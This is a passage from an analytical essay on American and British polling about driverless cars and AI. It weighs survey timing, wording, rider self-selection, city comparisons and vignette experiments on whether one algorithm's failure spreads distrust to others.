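| 2021 | 37% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 36% (late in the year) |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | – |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | – |

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the concerned share rose by 14 points in a single year and has barely moved since. But between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The overall figure would therefore miss an event that frightened young adults and reassured older ones.

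Worry about catastrophe has been less steady. When YouGov put its question to 20,810 adults in April 2023, 46% were concerned. By late 2024 that had fallen to 36%, though it was 49% among people who thought they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs. In Othman's survey, by contrast, well-informed people trusted self-driving cars more than others did. Concern rose again between March and mid-2025 (YouGov, 2025).

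By 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to be concerned that AI would end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the 2026 figures at 61% and 44%.

Other 2026 polls also found widespread concern. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In the autumn, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought it was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Gallup (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly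 fell from 31% to 27% in a year, although it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%.

### After the crashes and after ChatGPT

YouGov's British polling provides the best test of timing because the series started early enough. YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or artificial intelligence was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by the middle of 2023 (YouGov, 2023). AI was the only cause on the list whose share rose in those final 15 months.

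The figure rose by two points over the six years of the first interval, which covers Herzberg's death and nearly all the early Autopilot crashes. It then rose by ten points in little more than a year, during the interval that covers the release of ChatGPT. If fatal car crashes had convinced many people that AI could destroy humanity, some sign of it should have appeared before 2022.

Two things weaken this test. The crashes were in America, so Britons would have heard less about them. The question also allows only three choices, so a person who becomes much more worried about AI may still leave it out if they rank it below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

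YouGov also asked Britons whether their government should have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, which respondents could support without giving up another choice. Support rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, so it had already risen substantially before ChatGPT. Crashes may have contributed to that earlier rise, but the COVID-19 pandemic happened in the same period and gave people an obvious reason to want contingency plans for all kinds of threats.

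Besides the release of ChatGPT, the AI news of those months included a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, shortly before the 2023 survey. In it, senior figures in the field ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov's question was about extinction, so the statement probably explains part of the ten points. American concern later fell from 46% to 36%, as we would expect if some of the worry came from headlines that people then forgot. Pew's broader measure did not fall, which suggests that concern about AI in daily life had longer-lasting causes, such as using the products or seeing their effects at work.

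In the US, the Cruise crash of October 2023 comes closest to testing whether a driverless-car accident raises concern about AI. On 20 November, after several weeks of bad news about Cruise, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 Americans about human extinction from AI, and 43% were concerned, three points fewer than in April. The test is weak because the victim survived and the story was mostly about Cruise's honesty. But worry about AI was near its peak that year, so people were presumably as ready as they had ever been to connect a robotaxi with AI, and concern still did not rise.

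### Whether worry about AI makes people warier of cars

Driverless car crashes might make people worry about AI, but the influence could also run the other way. Someone who has read that AI might escape human control could easily be less willing to ride in a driverless car.

Fear of self-driving cars rose by 13 points between AAA's 2022 and 2023 surveys, and concern about AI rose by a similar 14 points between Pew's surveys in the same years. ChatGPT came out between AAA's two surveys but about two weeks before Pew's 2022 survey, which ran in mid-December and found concern barely higher than in 2021.

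The timing weakens the case that fear of AI in general made drivers more afraid of driverless cars in 2023. AAA's results for 2016, 2017 and 2019 all came out in March. If the 2023 survey kept to that schedule, drivers answered it within about three months of ChatGPT's release, before most of that year's public debate about AI. A new fear of AI would have had to form and spread to cars very quickly. News about Tesla is a simpler explanation because it was already about cars. The next two years also fit poorly, since concern about AI stayed level from 2023 to 2025 while fear of the cars fell by seven points.

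The AAA Foundation's result on trains is also a problem for the idea. If people were becoming warier of machines in general, their comfort with automated subways should have fallen along with their comfort with robotaxis, but it rose. The idea could still be right if passengers don't think of an automated train as AI. Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019), who surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries, started from the observation that people understand a new technology by anchoring it in something they already know. For a driverless car, that could be the car they drive now or AI. General worry about AI should matter much only to people who think of the car as AI.

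The partisan gap in American opinion about AI also does not show up in YouGov's May 2026 survey on driverless cars. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If even a third of that gap carried over to cars, Democrats should be about eight points more worried about driverless cars than Republicans. In the YouGov survey, 67% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans were worried about them. However, the party samples were small, and Democrats may have other reasons to like driverless cars that cancel out the effect of their views on AI.

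The results for young adults support the idea slightly more. Their concern about AI rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, and the share who were very worried about driverless cars rose from 16% to 26% in YouGov's. But YouGov had fewer than 300 respondents under 30 in each survey. Its "very worried" share also fell by ten points among people aged 30 to 44 and rose by 11 among those over 65, and Pew found no similar changes in comparable age groups. Changes of that size in YouGov's surveys may be mostly noise.

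Overall, I'd put it no higher than a small effect that the polls can't rule out.

Pew asked about driverless cars and about the speed of AI in the same February 2026 survey. The two totals (71% uncomfortable, 63% "too quickly") imply that at least 34% of adults gave both answers. Those people could have started with either worry, or could be cautious about new technology of every kind. Pew's panel members answer surveys repeatedly, so researchers could follow the same people over time and check which worry came first.

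### Worry about jobs

Polls about driverless cars usually focus on safety, but many people are at least as worried about work. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a study of 4,631 members of Pew's panel, led by Behram Wali of the University of California San Diego. Around 85% expected driverless cars to lead to job losses. About 46% thought the cars would widen the income gap between richer and poorer Americans, and 6% thought they would narrow it. More than 62% probably or definitely would not want to ride in one. The study came out in 2026, but the answers may be several years older, so they may not reflect opinion since the recent growth of robotaxis.

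Wali concludes that willingness to use the cars is "directly tied" to fears about jobs and inequality, but the connection is not simple. People with more education, higher incomes and more knowledge of the technology were more willing to ride, but also more likely to expect it to disrupt jobs and worsen inequality. A belief that 85% of people share also cannot explain much of the difference between those who would ride and those who wouldn't.

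In Britain, more than 60% expected driverless vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs, and Auto Express reports that this worried people more than safety did. When YouGov asked Americans in 2026 about the disadvantages of a driverless taxi, equal shares (59%) chose technical malfunctions and job losses for human drivers. A year earlier, 65% had chosen malfunctions and 59% job losses, so concern about malfunctions may have eased a little while concern about jobs did not. Safety came first for Londoners, whose main concerns in a June 2026 poll for the Greater London Authority were how the cars would respond to unexpected situations (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%).

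Each uneventful year for driverless cars gives people a reason to worry less about crashes and more about drivers' jobs, because a taxi company can only replace its drivers with cars that work. A crash should have the opposite effect. If a poll only asks whether people are "worried about driverless cars", its result combines both worries, which may be one reason YouGov's figure hardly moved between 2025 and 2026.

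Jobs are also the most obvious link between driverless cars and AI in general. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on Interstate 35. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but he only expected to see the trucks.

In a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Fear for jobs may lead to other fears about AI, or pessimists may just give pessimistic answers to most questions.

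The expectation that AI will reduce jobs predates today's chatbots. Axios' *Americans are confused about AI* reports that 71% of the 2,200 adults in a 2021 Morning Consult poll thought AI would reduce employment opportunities. Pew asked a different question, about the next 20 years, but found similar shares expecting fewer jobs, 64% in its 2024 figures and 71% in its 2026 figures. People are much less worried about their own work. The share of employed adults very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

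### How a sponsor's wording changes the result

Within eight months of 2026, one organisation reported that 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis and another that 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxi, but many still have concerns* attributes the 55% figure to Cox Automotive, which sells services to the car industry. The 81% figure comes from a March survey of 2,023 adults paid for by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules, according to Yanni India News' *Ford BlueCruise Linked To 3 Deaths* (2026).

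Both findings can be true, in which case at least 36% of Americans are both open to robotaxis and concerned about them, a reasonable position for someone who has never seen one. "Open to" includes everyone who hasn't ruled the idea out, and "concerned" includes everyone with a reservation, so each sponsor chose the word that puts undecided people on its side. Even in Cox's own survey, 61% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi were not comfortable without a human driver, and 64% would want the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles* (2026).

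Pollsters with no stake in the answer also get different numbers. In February, Pew found 71% of Americans uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and YouGov found 63% in its eight-country poll. AAA's 2025 survey found that 61% were afraid to ride but only 53% would not hail a robotaxi, FI Magazine reported. In 2019, 71% were afraid of riding in a fully self-driving car, but 53% told AAA they would be comfortable with self-driving vehicles in more limited uses, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Questions about catastrophe also get different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival, well above the share of either liberals or conservatives who told YouGov they were concerned that it would end humanity.

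Poll results depend as much on who answers as on the wording. In Cox's survey, 18% of Americans said they had used a robotaxi, against 10% in Gallup's poll of October 2025, 5% in Pew's and 4% in YouGov's. The US has about 270 million adults, so 18% would be nearly 49 million people. Waymo, by far the largest operator, would need almost two years to give that many rides at its 2026 rate of 500,000 paid rides a week, even if nobody rode twice. Cox must have reached unusually keen people, or many of its respondents counted something else as a robotaxi, such as a friend's Tesla.

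## People who ride in driverless cars or live among them

Americans who have ridden in driverless cars like them far more than other Americans do. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. According to Marketplace, Cox Automotive's 2026 survey found that 83% of riders had a better opinion of the cars after their ride.

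Riding in a driverless car may change people's minds, but the gap between riders and non-riders could also be a selection effect, because the most willing people ride first. Researchers need to know who the riders are to tell these explanations apart, and pollsters don't even agree on how many riders there are.

### Who counts as a rider

| Survey | When | What people said they had done | Share |
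|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | June 2025 | Been a passenger in an autonomous vehicle, robotaxi or driverless vehicle | 5% |
| Gallup | October 2025 | Ridden in a driverless car | 10% |
| Pew | February 2026 | Ridden in a driverless car | 5% |
| Arizona State University researchers | February–March 2026 | Ridden in an autonomous vehicle | 7% |
| Cox Automotive | 2026 | Used a robotaxi | 18% |

The 7% comes from a survey of 8,567 adults that Batur and Pendyala describe in *America meets the self-driving car*. Timing cannot explain the differences, because the share of people who have ever ridden in a driverless car should only go up, yet Pew's figure is half of Gallup's from four months earlier. Wording explains less than one might expect, since YouGov asked the broadest question in the table and got one of the lowest figures.

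Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as a ride. Long, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, surveyed passengers on a self-driving shuttle in Florida and found that about 77% had previous experience with "automated riding". The researchers had not defined the term strictly, so it included cars with lane keeping or automatic cruise control. Careless answers can also inflate the reported share when the true share is small. If 5% of respondents tick "yes" without reading the question, a true figure of 5% becomes nearly 10%.

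Even 5% may be too high. If Waymo's paid rides grew fairly smoothly from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in early 2026, the company had given roughly 18 to 25 million rides by the time of Pew's survey. Five percent of American adults is about 13.5 million people, so that is fewer than two Waymo rides per person. Some rides carried several people, but regular customers took many of them. Some of the people who told Pew they had ridden in a driverless car probably used another company's service, a test shuttle, or a Tesla with somebody at the wheel.

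Cox's 18% is even further off, so many of the people its 83% is based on had probably used something other than a robotaxi or answered carelessly.

### Riders and everyone else

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders said they would be comfortable alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden in one. This result is closer to Pew's than it looks, because Batur and Pendyala counted "somewhat comfortable" answers and Pew's 40% excludes them.

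Their data also show that riders differ from the general public. About 13% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1% of those over 65. So had 18% of people with graduate degrees, compared with 3% of those with some college or an associate degree. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. James reports a similar profile from Gallup's poll. Younger, richer and better-educated people, and men, are also more comfortable with driverless cars in general.

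Batur and Pendyala write that nothing matters more for comfort than firsthand experience, but one of their own results suggests that riders may have been more relaxed people to begin with. Riders were more than four times as likely as others to feel comfortable sharing a self-driving car with strangers, even though someone who takes a robotaxi alone learns nothing about strangers.

An older survey suggests how large the selection effect could be. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analyzed answers from 1,000 US adults in late 2020, when hardly anyone could have ridden in a driverless car. Support for autonomous vehicles was 42% among people who had never used ride-hailing apps such as Uber before the pandemic and above 60% among those who had, whether they used the apps a few times a year or almost daily. The gap remained after adjusting for demographic differences and experience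 with AI. Robotaxi passengers presumably come mostly from people who already use ride-hailing, so they would have been about 20 points more favorable than others before their first robotaxi ride.

Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference between riders and non-riders, though. In a group of 1,000 adults matching Pew's results, 50 would have ridden, and 20 of those would be very comfortable. About 48 of the other 950 would be too. If no ride had changed anyone's mind, then 20 of the 68 very comfortable people, or about 30%, were comfortable before they rode. Early in 2026 Waymo mainly served six metropolitan areas, where about one American in nine lives, and Pew found discomfort in every region. For 30% of them to have ridden, very comfortable people would have had to travel a good deal or be unusually likely to live in those areas. It seems likelier that the ride made some people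 more comfortable, though miscounted riders make this calculation rough.

JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) adds an intermediate group, people who live where robotaxis operate and have seen one but haven't ridden. The share confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle was 76% among riders, 34% among this group and 20% in a national sample. JD Power calls experience a main driver of trust. That may be right, but the 42-point gap between riders and the intermediate group combines the effect of riding with whatever led some people to ride and others not to. The local groups were also small, totaling 773 people across five cities, and JD Power noted that customers were still using robotaxis mostly as a novelty.

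### The same people before and after a ride

Researchers can remove some of the selection effect by questioning the same people twice. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) did this with 30 people driving a Mercedes on a German motorway. The car drives itself in slow traffic, up to 60 kilometers an hour. The driver may look away but must take over when prompted, so the system falls between driver assistance and a driverless car. Participants watched a two-minute video, answered a questionnaire, drove, and answered it again. The system was on for about three minutes at a time, typically five times per person.

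Trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale, a very large change for perhaps a quarter of an hour of automated driving. Participants' expectations of how useful the system would be rose even more, from 4.00 to 6.29. Smaller changes in perceived safety (4.43 to 4.70) and anxiety (1.87 to 1.56) were not statistically significant. With 30 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and anxiety had little room to fall. Still, the result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that trust can recover while fear remains.

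The drivers were volunteers from a university's pool, and most were enthusiastic about technology. No comparison group drove the same car by hand and answered the same questions, so some of the increase could reflect a pleasant outing in an expensive car or a wish to please the researchers. A change this large is unlikely to be due to politeness alone, but the researchers did not question the participants again a month later, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

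Rides can also go badly. Between May and July 2022, Long and colleagues questioned 161 people in Dunedin, Florida, before and after they rode a shuttle for at least ten minutes. The shuttle had no steering wheel, carried an attendant and traveled at up to 20 kilometers an hour. A research assistant on board counted every abrupt stop. At least ten earlier test-ride studies, with between 17 and 532 participants, had not recorded how comfortable the ride was, so they treated all rides alike.

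Most passengers' opinions did not change, but the more often the shuttle braked sharply, the more likely passengers were to become less comfortable with it. The shuttle stopped for overtaking cars, for branches hanging into the road and when its communications dropped out. Passengers could see that the drivers behind were annoyed. During the study, another vehicle rear-ended the shuttle just after it braked. Nobody was hurt, but all four participants on board became more negative about riding in the shuttle and about driving near it. Four people are far too few for a statistical estimate, but researchers have rarely recorded people's opinions both before and after a crash they were in.

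The two studies are consistent if people judge the cars by how the ride felt. But how a ride feels is poor evidence of safety. Suppose a passenger takes fifty trips of five miles each. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a police-reportable crash about once every 250,000 miles. If a robotaxi crashed ten times as often, the passenger would still have a 99% chance of completing all fifty trips without a crash. Someone who trusts the cars after fifty smooth rides may well be right, but would have trusted a much more dangerous car in the same way. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers who never encountered a system's limits soon overestimated it and became careless.

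People's stated attitudes to driverless cars may also be a poor guide to how they behave in one. Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Want a Ride?*, asked twelve people about their attitudes, then had them read, drink and use a phone behind the wheel while a car drove itself along a test track. Their attitudes did not predict whether they touched the controls. The researchers conclude that surveys without field tests may be unreliable, but a study of twelve people could have detected only a very strong relationship.

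### Cities with robotaxis

People rarely choose where to live because of robotaxis, so comparing residents of places with and without them avoids much of the self-selection among riders. But companies choose which cities to operate in, and they prefer those with friendly officials and many likely customers.

San Francisco has the best polling record because the same group asked voters the same question twice. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support for letting driverless vehicles carry passengers in the city rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. The later poll covered 802 voters and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. Over roughly the same period, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell by only seven points in AAA's polls, so the change in San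 Francisco probably had a local cause.

GrowSF, a political group that favors the cars, credits familiarity and the vehicles' safety record. Supporters' answers partly fit this explanation. When the pollsters asked why they supported the cars, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers and another 16% said they were safer than ride-hailing. But in September 2023 residents were judging both Cruise and Waymo, and GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) says that incidents involving Cruise in particular had fed skepticism. Cruise's cars left the streets a month later, and some voters may have changed their minds because they had disliked Cruise and it was gone.

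Opinion of self-driving cars probably held steady between GrowSF's poll and a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters. In the Chronicle poll, 42% thought the cars were a good thing, 18% a bad thing, and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit, which republished the article. The favorable share was lower than in GrowSF's poll, which offered no "mixed" answer, but among people who took a side, 70% were favorable in both polls.

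It had held steady through an embarrassing winter for Waymo. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. City supervisors held a hearing in March 2026.

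In a 2026 poll by the safety campaign SAVE-US, 36% of respondents in Austin, Texas, considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, Fox 7 Austin reported. Austin has had driverless taxis for longer, which fits the idea that familiarity reassures people. But Austin is also a younger city with a large technology industry, and there was no earlier round of the poll to show whether opinion there already differed before the cars arrived.

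Austin respondents were also the most hostile to Tesla. In Austin, 73% said Tesla should lose its permission to run Robotaxi until it could show the service was safe, compared with 60% in Dallas and 65% in Houston. SAVE-US campaigns for stricter rules, and its question invites agreement, but respondents in all three cities presumably heard the same question, so its wording probably doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps people who see both companies' cars learn to tell them apart, as Bike Pittsburgh's members seemed to do with Uber. Or Austin residents may have disliked Tesla for other reasons, including political ones.

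Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports the same gap between places in a national survey of more than 3,000 people. In areas Waymo serves, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo's areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere.

Part of the effect of living among the cars may come from watching other people use them. In *From Trial to Deployment*, a 2025 survey about driverless taxis already in full service, more than 76% of respondents said that seeing more people use the taxis increased their own trust. About 66% considered the taxis safe and only 5% did not. Such self-reports are unreliable, but the result is plausible, because people who see a stranger get calmly out of a driverless car can tell that the trip went well without having to ride in one themselves.

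### Complaints and attacks

Residents who object to robotaxis often have reasons that crash statistics don't measure. Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transportation chief, told the Chronicle that the cars tend to stop in bike lanes and add to congestion, partly because they drive around empty. He also doubts the companies' safety figures, since extra traffic can lead to more crashes that the robotaxis themselves don't cause. In Austin, residents have filed dozens of complaints about vehicles stalling, speeding and crashing.

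Views also differed by politics in San Francisco, where 25% of self-described progressives called the cars a good thing and 30% a bad thing, while moderates favored them by 54% to 10%. Tumlin attributed progressives' suspicion to the threat to jobs, and drivers' unions do much of the lobbying for tighter rules. The consultant Brad Templeton thought the suspicion might come from distrust of corporations or a dislike of AI.

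A few people have attacked the cars. Critics in San Francisco immobilized them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. In February 2024 a crowd in the city's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations, and in June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Such attacks get far more attention than polls but are weak evidence of public opinion. GrowSF's second poll, which found 67% support, took place a month after the Los Angeles fires. The motives are also unclear. Someone who burns a robotaxi at an immigration protest may be angry at the government, technology companies or the car's cameras, and may have no view on how well the software drives.

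### Whether comfort with the cars carries over to AI

No survey or experiment described here isolates the effect of riding in a driverless car on worry about AI in general, but a few come close enough to be useful.

Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transportation to be more reliable, and about three times as likely to support public investment in it. But about three-quarters of all respondents wanted to be able to take manual control, and a similar share wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Riders were just as likely as non-riders to want each of these. Even if riding makes people trust the machine, it apparently doesn't make them want less control over it. Worry about general AI is largely worry about losing control, so a smooth ride may not reduce it.

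The most direct test, *TRUCE-AV* (2025), measured people's general tendency to trust automation before and after two drives in a simulated automated vehicle. The average score was 3.24 before and 3.37 after, a difference well within chance. The analysis compared before and after scores for only about 24 people, so it would probably have missed anything short of a fairly large change. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues could have run the same test on a real road, but they measured general trust in technology only before the drive, as background information.

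Horowitz and colleagues asked the same people about AI in vehicles, surgery, cyber defense and weapons. Moving from the bottom to the top of the study's scale of AI experience and knowledge went with a 9% rise in support for vehicles, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defense, but no significant rise for weapons. Support was linked to using AI, not to scores on factual questions about it. Attitudes to different systems are therefore related to some extent. But "using AI" in this survey meant things like taking a film recommendation from Netflix, and people who like technology may both use more of it and support more of it.

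Opinions of one autonomous system can also change while opinions of another stay the same. Between the 2018 and 2020 rounds, average support for autonomous vehicles stayed at about 2.4 on a four-point scale, while support for autonomous weapons fell from 2.20 to 2.03 and support for cyber defense fell from 2.57 to 2.36. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews research on attitudes to AI in several fields and reports that experience of automated vehicles is associated with acceptance of them, but that finding applies only to the vehicles.

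Carnegie Endowment's *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (2025) found that San Francisco Bay Area residents were more concerned than other Californians about biased AI, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact) and declining quality of work, but less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Carnegie suggests that heavier use of AI has made people more aware of its risks. The survey results it reports do not cover driverless cars, so they cannot show whether people who have grown used to the cars remain worried about AI. Many Bay Area residents also work with AI or for the companies that build it, and this difference from other Californians matters more here.

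Pew could run a better test with its February 2026 survey, which covered both driverless cars and the speed of AI, by comparing riders' answers on AI with everyone else's. With only about 250 riders, the comparison would miss small differences, and any difference it found might reflect who chooses to ride rather than the effect of riding. A robotaxi company could run a stronger test by offering free rides to a random half of the people on a waiting list and asking everyone on the list about both the cars and AI a few months later. Some people would not use the rides, but the two groups would start out alike because the offers were random.

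## Experiments on whether one system's failure lowers trust in others

Psychologists have run many experiments on how people respond to hearing that a system has failed. In these vignette experiments, researchers randomly give people different versions of a short story and then ask them all the same questions. Such experiments are common because they cost much less than giving free rides to a random half of a waiting list.

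In before-and-after polls, the main weakness is that other news could explain the change. Random assignment addresses this. Two randomly assigned groups surveyed at the same time have lived through the same news, and they differ in age, politics and liking for technology only by chance. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the stories caused the difference.

These experiments lack realism because people read a paragraph on a paid survey site, answer within minutes and usually never hear about the matter again. They are therefore good for testing whether people draw a particular conclusion from a failure, and sometimes for learning why, but they are much less useful for estimating how strongly a real crash affects people, or for how long.

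Researchers often report the size of a difference between two groups as Cohen's d, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). With a d of 0.35, a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

### A benefits error in Arkansas

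*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the largest set of experiments on spillover, with 13 studies and 3,724 people. The three marketing researchers preregistered every study, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting any data.

One study used a true story adapted from a news article. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, moved to Arkansas in 2008 and joined a state program that gave her 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 an algorithm recalculated her needs and cut her to 32 hours without explanation. About half of the 205 participants read this version. The rest read the same article with "a person" in place of "an algorithm".

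People who had read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm working for the state of Kentucky was to miscalculate disability benefits, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Those who had read about a person rated a person working for Kentucky. The algorithm averaged 5.32 and the person 4.84. The researchers found the same kind of gap in other services and with other participants:

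| Participants and task | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Nationally representative sample, Social Security | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Technology workers, fraud checks | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Online workers, unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Nationally representative sample, disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.77 | 0.35 |
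| Parents, family benefits | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Online workers, consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The two nationally representative samples both gave a d of 0.35, which is probably the best single estimate for the American public.

The failures also affected what people said they would do. In one comparison, some parents read about a faulty algorithm and others read about a faulty official. The first group was less willing to apply for family benefits calculated by another algorithm than the second group was to apply for benefits calculated by another official (d = 0.55). In a study about police monitoring of child abuse, people rated their trust in a different police department at 2.5 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.0 if it used a person.

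Knowing about AI did not reduce the effect. The technology workers showed about the same gap as everyone else, and in another study the gap did not depend on how well people scored on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. In Othman's survey, people who already knew about self-driving cars did lose much less trust after reading about accidents. These results are compatible because Othman asked about knowledge of the product itself, and a person can understand machine learning without knowing anything about Kentucky's benefits software. Attitudes mattered more than knowledge, as Longoni and colleagues found a reliable gap only among people who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 on discomfort with new technology, though the average participant scored 3.4.

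A serious gap in the design of these studies is that every participant read about a failure. Some may have already believed that algorithms are worse than people at deciding who needs home care, and would have given the same answers without reading anything. In some of the studies, the researchers told everyone that 35–40% of such calculations are inaccurate, so that people would start from the same expectation, but didn't say whether algorithms or people had made those errors. The studies show that people expect more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much of that expectation came from reading about the failure.

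Some of the stories about people were also odd. One adapted headline began "Poorly trained Universal Credit person", referring to Britain's main welfare payment. It's hard to believe that one official miscalculated payments across a whole country, and anyone who did believe it would probably consider it a freak event. The same headline about an algorithm sounds like ordinary news because an algorithm applies the same rule to everybody.

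### Why another algorithm comes under suspicion

Longoni and colleagues explain the effect with an old finding that people tend to see members of their own group as varied and members of other groups as much the same. Algorithms, in their account, are an extreme case of another group, so people apply what they learn about one algorithm to others.

They tested this in two ways. First, participants in the unemployment-benefits study rated how similar the algorithms (or the people) doing this kind of work were to each other. Algorithms averaged 5.6 out of 7 and people 4.5, a large difference (d = 0.96). Perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the error, so some may have decided that the second algorithm would fail and then called the two alike to justify that prediction.

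The other test was stronger because it varied how similar the systems seemed. Some of its 403 participants were told that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms "share very few similarities". This lowered the expected likelihood of error for the second algorithm from 5.3 to 4.6 and shrank the gap between algorithm and person from 0.9 points to 0.2, which could easily be chance. If this works for cars, Zoox could limit the damage from a Waymo crash by explaining how its cars differ. The experiment probably overstates how well that would work, because participants also read that it would be hard to put these algorithms into one group, which comes close to telling them what to answer. They also had no reason to doubt what they read, while drivers would have good reason to doubt Zoox.

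The paper's title says that people "overgeneralize", but the experiments don't show how much generalizing would be right. Longoni and colleagues argue that the systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own. Still, contractors can use similar methods and data and make the same mistakes. People are right to generalize within one robotaxi fleet, where the cars share software. It is less clear how far they should generalize from a Waymo to a Zoox, and the public has almost no information to judge by.

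In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), Dai, Wang and colleagues also found, across four experiments in different contexts, that people generalize more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. They explain this differently, attributing it to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. People expect a machine that sends out the wrong bill to repeat the mistake, whereas a person would probably be more careful next time.

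Inflexibility cannot be the whole explanation. It gives people a reason to expect the same system to fail again, but they will expect a different system to fail only if they think it is similar enough to share the weakness. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If similarity matters most, a company should stress how its system differs from the one that failed. If inflexibility matters most, the company whose system failed should show that it has fixed the fault. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier work by Berger and others in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake lost more confidence in it than they would have in a human adviser, except when the algorithm could learn. Waymo made this kind of repair when it recalled its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, but such a repair also confirms that the whole fleet had the fault.

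Another study by Longoni and colleagues bears on cars. In it, 304 people read about benefit errors in Michigan and then rated how likely Ohio was to make errors. They gave 5.4 to an algorithm working alone, 4.6 to a person, and 4.3 to an algorithm that made a first calculation for a person who then decided. If people think about cars in the same way, a robotaxi crash should hurt the reputation of other robotaxis more than that of driver assistance, which a human supervises. The result may only show that people expect a human check to catch mistakes. In driving, that expectation can be wrong, since Joshua Brown and the safety driver in Uber's test car were both supposed to be watching the road when their cars crashed.

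In the other study, 299 people read about a benefits scandal caused by an algorithm, a person or a company. They expected another algorithm to fail (5.1) more than another person (4.5) or another company (4.2). So a crash may hurt rival firms more if people see it as a failure of self-driving software rather than of one company. That would fit the reaction in Pittsburgh after Herzberg's death, when many members of the cycling group were angry at Uber but still approved of testing in the city.

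### An office assistant that sabotages its coworkers

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) avoided the main flaw in the benefits studies by including participants who read about no failure. It focused more on wrongdoing than on mistakes.

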